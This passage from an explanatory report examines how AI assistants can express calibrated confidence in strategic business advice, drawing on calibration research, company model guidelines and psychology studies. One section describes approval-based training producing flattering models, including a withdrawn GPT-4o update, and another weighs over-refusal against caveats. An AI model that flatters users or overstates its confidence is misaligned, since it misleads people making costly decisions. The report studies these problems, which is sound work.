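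The researchers then had DeepSeek write 100 claims about people's lives, each with its own confidence, which makes the task closer to giving a strategic answer. They could check 88 of the claims against Wikipedia. The 83 that were right had an average confidence of 92%, and the five that were wrong had an average of 83%, so a typical false claim would pass a threshold of 75%. Five mistakes are too few for a reliable average, and the study didn't cover advice.

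Models may state high confidence out of habit. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three small open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that their confidence was mostly high even when they were wrong. Training with a reward for accurate confidence didn't fully correct this in one of them, Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

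Wang and colleagues think this happens because a model learns only from the answers it produces. If it almost never gives a confidence of 30%, training can rarely reward it for doing so when 30% is right. When they first trained the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence, the later training worked better.

Other researchers have had more success with rewards alone. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model that stated confidence *p* a reward of 2*p* − *p*² when it was right and −*p*² when it was wrong. If its true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = *q*, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. Training cut the share of its wrong answers given with high confidence (above 70%) from 88.6% to 3.9%. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5%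 to 35.8%, so the model mostly got better at signalling when it might be wrong.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to flag weak steps while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without a flag and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without a flag and earned 0 with one. Under these rewards, flagging earns more points on average when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that the model flagged rose from 38% to 59%. For a strategic plan, a flag on one weak step would be more useful than a single score for the whole plan, because it would show the managers what to check.

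These tests suggest that it is worth asking a current assistant for a confidence figure, and that the client should treat a low figure as a reason to check the answer and give less weight to a high one. But all the tests used questions with known answers, so nobody yet knows how well the figures work for a claim such as "accountants will recommend your software".

### How training can favor agreement

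Developers often train models on people's ratings, such as a choice between two answers or a thumbs-up, which makes the models more likely to write the kind of answer people preferred. People rate strategic advice years before the result is known, when a manager can easily tell whether the assistant praised a plan but not whether the plan will fail.

Suppose half the plans that managers bring to an assistant are bad, and that managers approve of praise 90% of the time and of criticism 60% of the time. An assistant that praises every plan will get 90% approval, while one that praises the good plans and criticizes the bad ones will get 75%. Training on approval would favor the first assistant, even though managers can't use its praise to distinguish good plans from bad ones.

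In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check.

Approval is only one source of false assurance. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers and then on preferences made the models better at abstaining in most situations. The next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, made them worse at it. The researchers suspect that rewards for clear-cut right answers teach models to give definite answers. This fits the argument about tests better than the argument about flattery.

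The one important exception was questions that, like "Tell us how to win the market," leave out facts needed to answer them. Tülu's training made the model worse overall at abstaining on these, with a sharp drop in the first stage, which trained it on example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues think those examples may have contained too few incomplete questions.

The payroll company's managers can check for flattery by describing their plan in two new conversations, once as their own and once as a rival's. If the assistant finds serious faults only in the rival's version, they should take those faults seriously.

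### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec contains OpenAI's published instructions for how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", express uncertainty, and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. If the assistant can't carry out an instruction, it should say so and follow the rest, refusing only if there is no way to proceed. In the payroll company's case, the assistant would say that it can't predict the regulator's decision and still help with everything else.

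OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026. The update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version made some of these instructions easier to override than others. Stating assumptions and expressing uncertainty were "guidelines", which a user could override implicitly, for example through the tone of a request. A user could override the rule against flattery only explicitly. A manager who writes "just the plan, keep it short" might therefore get fewer caveats, but shouldn't get more praise.

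The Model Spec doesn't specify how confident an assistant should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, point out that the December 2025 version gives "only a vague ranking", in which a right answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. Any confidence threshold between 0 and 1 fits that ranking, so an assistant that answers when it is 5% sure and one that waits until it is 95% sure could both claim to follow it.

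Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to admit when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Understating a well-founded claim therefore breaks the rule too. The constitution also treats unhelpfulness as a real downside. It warns against vague answers and needless caveats, and asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make.

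The two companies want much the same answer for the payroll company. Anthropic's document puts more weight on the harm done by too much caution, but it doesn't set a threshold either, and it leaves Claude to judge which caveats are needless. A single threshold would be wrong for most questions, since a mistake about the cost of a few phone calls matters much less than one about a $1.5 million launch.

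Written instructions also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models didn't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests to measure how well the models follow it.

### Whether advisors should refuse more often

The best argument for refusing more often is that people ignore caveats. Kalai and colleagues note that it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to give it to someone who will ignore the warning. The Kenyan trial supports this. The weaker businesses did worse despite a warning that the AI advisor could be wrong, and their owners would have been better off if it had refused to help.

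But the advisor couldn't have told from the owners' messages which ones to refuse, and refusing everyone would have deprived the stronger businesses of any gain they made from its advice. It could have asked the owners about their finances and made fewer generic suggestions.

The main argument against refusing is that the client has to decide anyway. If the assistant won't discuss the accounting firms, the managers will still choose whether to sign with them, perhaps without noticing that the best outcome depends on how many restaurants the firms serve. A refusal protects the company only if the advice would have led the managers to a worse decision.

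An advisor can also make its caveats harder to ignore by building them into the plan. Suppose it is badly overconfident, and there is really a 10% chance that referrals quadruple new customers, a 30% chance that they double them, and a 60% chance that nothing changes. If the advisor recommends a national launch with a warning that the managers ignore, the expected loss is about $720,000. If it recommends a trial in one city and a national launch only if the trial succeeds, the expected gain is about $90,000. The managers don't have to remember the warning, because the trial will show them that the advisor was too optimistic.

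Some decisions, such as buying a rival or selling the company, don't allow a trial. When a mistake would be costly and permanent, and the client can't check the claim, the advisor should decline to give a verdict and name someone who can. It can still help the client prepare for that conversation, for instance by listing the market shares and contracts that a competition lawyer will ask about.

### Three answers to the payroll company

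Suppose the managers have said that winning means having more customers than the leader within three years, and have told the advisor about their talks with the accounting firms. They ask again how to win the market. A confident advisor might write:

> I'd sign the accounting firms and launch nationally. Their referrals will bring in 240 new customers a month, and you'll pass the leader within three years.

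The second sentence states as fact something that has only a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) of happening. It also includes a promise the plan can't fulfill, since the company would have only about 6,800 customers after three years even if everything worked.

An advisor that refuses might write:

> I can't predict how your market will develop. Please consult a qualified business advisor.

Nothing in this is false, but the managers could have had it without supplying a single figure. A full answer might read:

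> At your current rates, you won't pass the market leader. You gain 60 customers a month and lose 2% of those you have, so you'll level off at about 3,000, while the leader has 12,000. I don't know why customers leave, so I'd start by calling the last 100 restaurants that cancelled, which two people can do in a week. If one fault explains many of the cancellations, I'd fix it before looking for more customers. Next, I'd try selling through accounting firms in one city for three months, for about $100,000. I think there's a 70% chance the firms will sign and, if they do, perhaps a 40% chance that they'll quadruple your new customers. The 40% is mostly guesswork, so I wouldn't spend $1.5 million on a national launch until the trial has tested it. I'd launch if the city brings in at least 54 new customers, drop the idea if it brings in fewer than 27, and look for a cheaper version if the result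 is in between. Even if this works, you'll have about 6,500 customers in three years. Buying a rival could get you further, but I can't judge whether the regulator would allow it, so I'd ask a competition lawyer before making an offer. How much can you afford to lose? And if you can't pass the leader in three years, would you rather take longer or aim for profit instead? If $100,000 is too much, I'd still make the calls, and I'll suggest a cheaper test.

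The answer opens with bad news because the advisor is surest of it and the managers most need to hear it. It qualifies the ceiling of 3,000 only with "at your current rates", because adding "probably" would make the arithmetic look as doubtful as the forecasts. The leader could also collapse, but mentioning that would lengthen the answer without changing what the managers should do.

The advisor abstains completely by saying "I don't know why they left," and also suggests the easiest way to find out. The calls come first because they take two people a week and are worth making whatever the owners decide about risk or profit.

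The advisor gives the two forecasts separate probabilities because the 70% starts from a record of similar talks and the 40% does not. A general warning that "all forecasts are uncertain" would hide that difference. By calling the 40% "mostly guesswork", the advisor also explains why the managers should pay for a trial, and they can use the figures of 54 and 27 to decide what to do with the result.

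The advisor mentions buying a rival, because leaving it out would hide the only option that might meet the managers' target. It doesn't estimate how likely the regulator is to approve the purchase. It could produce an estimate, but the managers might rely on it in a decision they can't reverse, and a lawyer could give them a much better answer.

The questions come last so that the managers can start work before answering them. Only the owners can decide how much to risk. The arithmetic has also shown that they can't reach their goal by their deadline, so they have to give up one or the other. The advisor leaves out questions whose answers wouldn't change what the company should do this week.

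## How people respond to confident and doubtful advice

In the full answer to the payroll company, the advisor admits that it doesn't know why customers leave and that one of its figures is mostly guesswork. The managers may appreciate that, or they may prefer an advisor who seems surer. Psychologists have studied this choice for more than two decades, mostly with human advisors and simple predictions.

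### When confidence pays

In three experiments for *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone had college students compare two fictional financial advisors who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and in all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. In an early account of what seem to be the same experiments, Wake Forest University (2001) reported that the advisors judged 24 stocks and that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident one.

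That preference can lead people to choose the worse forecaster. Suppose two advisors pick the same 24 stocks, one giving each a 70% chance of rising and the other 95%, and 17 of them rise. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.207 and 0.265. The surer advisor did worse than someone who said 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25. Price and Stone attributed the preference to a "confidence heuristic", a shortcut in which people assume that a surer advisor knows more and is right more often.

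Confidence can backfire once people see a mistake. The psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues showed this with courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt, and in half the versions got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the sure witness more credible when the testimony didn't contain the error, but the doubtful witness more credible when it did.

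In a second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness more at first, but after learning that both had made a mistake about something else that day, they believed the doubtful one more. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from later experiments that a witness's credibility depends on whether the witness had good reason to be so confident.

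Both patterns can appear in the same task, depending on whether people find out if the advisor was right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 377 people to guess the weights of five strangers from photographs. An advisor then suggested a ten-pound range for each, with high or low confidence, and was either always right or always wrong. The table shows how far people moved from their own estimate toward the advisor's, from 0 (ignored the advice) to 1 (adopted it completely).

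| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Confident advisor | Unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free after every photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, the gap between confident and unsure advisors could be due to chance, and accuracy mattered much more. People moved 0.82 of the way toward accurate advisors and 0.53 toward inaccurate ones. Without feedback, they rated accurate and inaccurate advisors as equally accurate. When feedback cost a lottery ticket, 53% of those with an unsure advisor bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence made people less likely to buy feedback, whether the advisor was right or wrong.

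The payroll company's managers are in much the same position as the people without feedback, at least until they can score the advisor's early forecasts.

### Unsure advisors and uncertain forecasts

An advisor can be quite sure that an event is uncertain, as when someone says that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), which covers 11 studies and 4,806 people, separates uncertainty about the event from the advisor's own doubt.

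In the first six studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games. The advice came from betting markets, so it was always good, and the researchers varied only the advisor's wording. The table compares people's ratings of each wording with those of a flat prediction ("The Cubs will win"), with results from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

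| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance…" | Higher |
| "I am 57% confident that…" | Same |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am not sure, but…" | Lower |

People were also just as likely to follow the uncertain forecasts as the certain ones. In a later study, participants chose between two advisors, one who made definite predictions and one who gave approximate chances. When the advisor listed second gave the chances, 82.4% of participants chose that advisor, compared with 16.2% when the advisor listed second made the definite predictions.

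This seems to contradict Price and Stone, but both of their advisors gave probabilities, and the students preferred the advisor whose probabilities were more extreme. In Gaertig and Simmons's seventh study, people also liked uncertain advice more when the probability was larger. An advisor can therefore give a probability without losing credibility, but a 40% forecast may still be less persuasive than a 90% one.

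The distinction matters for wording because "I'm not sure" describes the advisor, while "a 57% chance" describes the game. It doesn't clearly explain why people rated "probably" lower but didn't object to "The Cubs are more likely to win", which means nearly the same thing. "Probably" may sound more hesitant. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports a similar advantage for impersonal wording, even when the speaker expresses no doubt.

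An advisor can give a range when forecasting a quantity. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 more studies, with 17,615 people. In one, some people read only that a football game would produce 45 points, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In the sports studies, adding a range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to use the forecast instead of their own. The forecasts in ten of the 12 studies came from a statistical model, not a person, so the result may carry over to AI assistants.

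A range was still no less persuasive when the researchers deliberately made some of the forecasts worse. An advisor that invents a range could therefore gain undeserved trust.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisors more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself seemed predictable. Advisors also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to another. An answer that is definite about the ceiling of 3,000 customers and doubtful about referrals may therefore seem more expert than one that uses the same tone throughout.

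### Doubt from an AI assistant

People tend to trust a model's answers more than they should. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read its explanations. People overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

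Steyvers calls the first problem a "calibration gap". He also described to UC Irvine (2025) a "discrimination gap", the difference between how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the explanations' wording reflected the model's confidence. Such wording could matter more in a strategic plan than in a quiz, because a plan has more room for explanation. Ten pages on the payroll industry might make the 40% estimate for referrals look well founded, even though they would contain nothing about the accounting firms' own clients.

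In an early test of doubtful wording, Kim and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

In the sports studies, people who trusted an unsure advisor less were discounting good advice. In the medical experiment, some of the AI's answers were wrong, so trusting it less when it sounded unsure helped. An advisor should therefore say "I'm not sure" only where it wants the client to rely on it less. If it says this about everything, the client will discount its good advice too.

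*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI's confidence more clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. This separation can matter more than accuracy. Suppose one assistant is right about 70 claims in 100 and gives 70% confidence for each. Another is right about only 65, but it gives 90% confidence for 50 claims, of which 45 are right, and 40% for the other 50, of which 20 are right. A manager has time to check and correct 50 claims. With the first assistant, the manager can't tell which claims to check and will leave about 15 mistakes uncorrected. With the second, the manager can check the 50 doubtful claims and will leave only five.

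This works only if the confidence figures are informative. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that people often trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even when the AI is inaccurate.

### What "likely" means

An advisor that avoids numbers has to use words such as "likely", and people disagree about what these mean. Suppose the advisor says that each of the accountant plan's three steps is "likely", given the ones before it. A manager who takes this to mean 55% will conclude that the whole plan has a 17% chance of working (0.55³). A colleague who takes it to mean 80% will conclude 51%, and the two may think they agree. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each phrase a spread of possible probabilities instead of a single one.

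Models can use phrases such as "very likely" differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's interpretations of 115 phrases from earlier research. They then had GPT-4o answer science questions using such phrases, and calculated the probability for each phrase that best fitted the model's right and wrong answers.

| Phrase | People's average interpretation | Best fit to GPT-4o's answers |
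|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

A person who read "very likely" in one of these answers would expect it to be right far more often than the fitted figure suggests. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from one old model on one set of questions, and GPT-4o didn't state them itself. The 0% for "likely" probably reflects the small number of answers that used the word.

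Duan and colleagues also tested how well the phrases, taken in their ordinary meaning, distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The phrases did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school math problems, where a right answer had more confident wording than a wrong one only about 41% of the time. Clients can avoid having to interpret the phrases by asking what percentage the assistant means by "likely", though the percentage may be badly calibrated too.

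People also combine verbal forecasts badly, as Mislavsky and Gaertig (2018) found in a working paper titled *60% + 60% = 60%, but Likely + Likely = Very Likely*. If two assistants each give the accounting firms a 60% chance of signing, managers will tend to average the figures to 60%, but if both say "likely", managers will tend to conclude that signing is very likely. That conclusion would make sense if the assistants had independent evidence, but they may have read the same articles.

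Yeh and colleagues argue for expressing confidence in words because people find it hard to reason with numerical probabilities. Their method estimates how likely a model's answer is to be right, then has another model rewrite the answer with a phrase that matches the estimate. This improved calibration by up to 58%, but models rather than people had rated how confident each phrase sounded. For a business decision, it seems easier to give the number and help the client use it.

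A percentage is most useful when a decision depends on a single event. If the managers are told that referrals have a 40% chance of quadrupling new customers, rather than that this is "possible", they can compare that figure with the 27% chance above which a national launch is better than doing nothing.

A frequency is better when the advisor has counted similar cases, because it shows where the number came from. For example, the advisor could say that of 100 talks like the company's, 50 reached a draft contract by this stage, and 35 of those ended in a signed agreement. This is the same 70% as before, but a manager can now ask which talks the advisor counted. The advisor shouldn't describe the 40% as "four in ten", because that would suggest it had counted cases when it hadn't.

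Ranges suit quantities that cluster around a middle value. If the advisor tells the managers to expect about 48 cancellations next month, with a usual range of 35 to 61, they won't panic at 57. A range would mislead the managers about the accountant plan, because it would hide the 51% chance that the plan adds nothing. The advisor should list that plan's possible outcomes and the chance of each instead.

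### Who is listening

Managers seem more willing than their staff to trust AI. In August 2026, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026) reported in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees. The survey included only 503 executives, so the difference between executives and managers could easily be due to chance.

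In a survey reported in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026), 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-checked AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. But executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the survey, thinks executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. He also points out that AI is good at the summaries leaders need and weaker on the details their staff deal with.

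If that is right, the payroll company's managers may doubt a forecast and act on it anyway, which is another reason to run the trial in one city first.

The survey measured what people say they trust rather than how they act, and it excluded people who don't use AI. Experiments give a more mixed picture of what happens when AI contradicts someone. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. After a short conversation, each person predicted how much money their partner had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate supposedly from an AI, but set by the researchers above or below their own, and made a final prediction.

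People were less confident after seeing the estimate, and those who rejected it lost more confidence than those who accepted it. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved toward the advice, compared with 14% of the more confident. This is a sensible way to use advice, but it requires people to know when their own judgment is good. The experiment had no comparison group without advice, so some of the drop in confidence might have come from answering twice.

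*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* also found skepticism toward AI advice. People first judged a pair of faces and then saw AI advice that contradicted their judgment. Those who correctly rejected bad advice were more confident than those who made errors, but those who correctly accepted a correction were no more confident than those who made errors. The payroll company's managers may therefore be uncomfortable changing a plan they have already chosen, even when the assistant is right.

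People seeking advice could write down their own estimate, and how sure they are of it, before asking for the advisor's. This would keep them from adopting the advisor's figure without noticing, though it might also make them more attached to their own. Giving reasons as well as numbers would help them decide which estimate to change.

### Two versions of one sentence

Suppose the advisor wants to tell the managers that the accounting firms will sign with a probability of 70%. It could write:

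> I'm not sure, but the accounting firms will probably sign.

Or it could write:

> There's about a 70% chance that the accounting firms will sign within six months, because about seven in ten similar talks that got this far ended in a signed agreement.

The first version combines the two wordings that people rated lowest in the sports studies. It also leaves the managers to guess how likely "probably" is and when the firms are expected to sign. The second is just as uncertain about whether the firms will sign, but the advisor gives a clear estimate and the reason for it. If the firms don't sign, the managers can see that this was one of the three cases in ten, and they can check whether the estimate of seven in ten was right.

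The model answer calls the 40% for referrals "mostly guesswork", which may cost the advisor some credibility. Here that is useful, because the advisor wants the managers to rely on the figure less until they have run the trial. It can soften the effect by saying what would replace the guess:

> I'd put the chance that referrals quadruple your new customers at 40%, but that's mostly guesswork. A three-month trial would give you a much better figure.

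No experiment has tested wording like this in strategic advice. The studies used ball games, stocks, strangers' weights and quiz questions, where people judged one prediction at a time and couldn't influence the result. A strategic plan contains many linked claims, several managers may have to agree on it, and how they carry it out affects whether the forecast comes true. The Kenyan trial came closer, but every owner with the AI advisor received the same warning that the advisor could be wrong, so the trial can't show whether the warning helped.

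Researchers could test this by giving several hundred companies the same plan, but stating in only some copies that a key figure was a guess. They could then record how many companies ran a trial before spending heavily, how many stopped when the trial failed, and how much each company earned.
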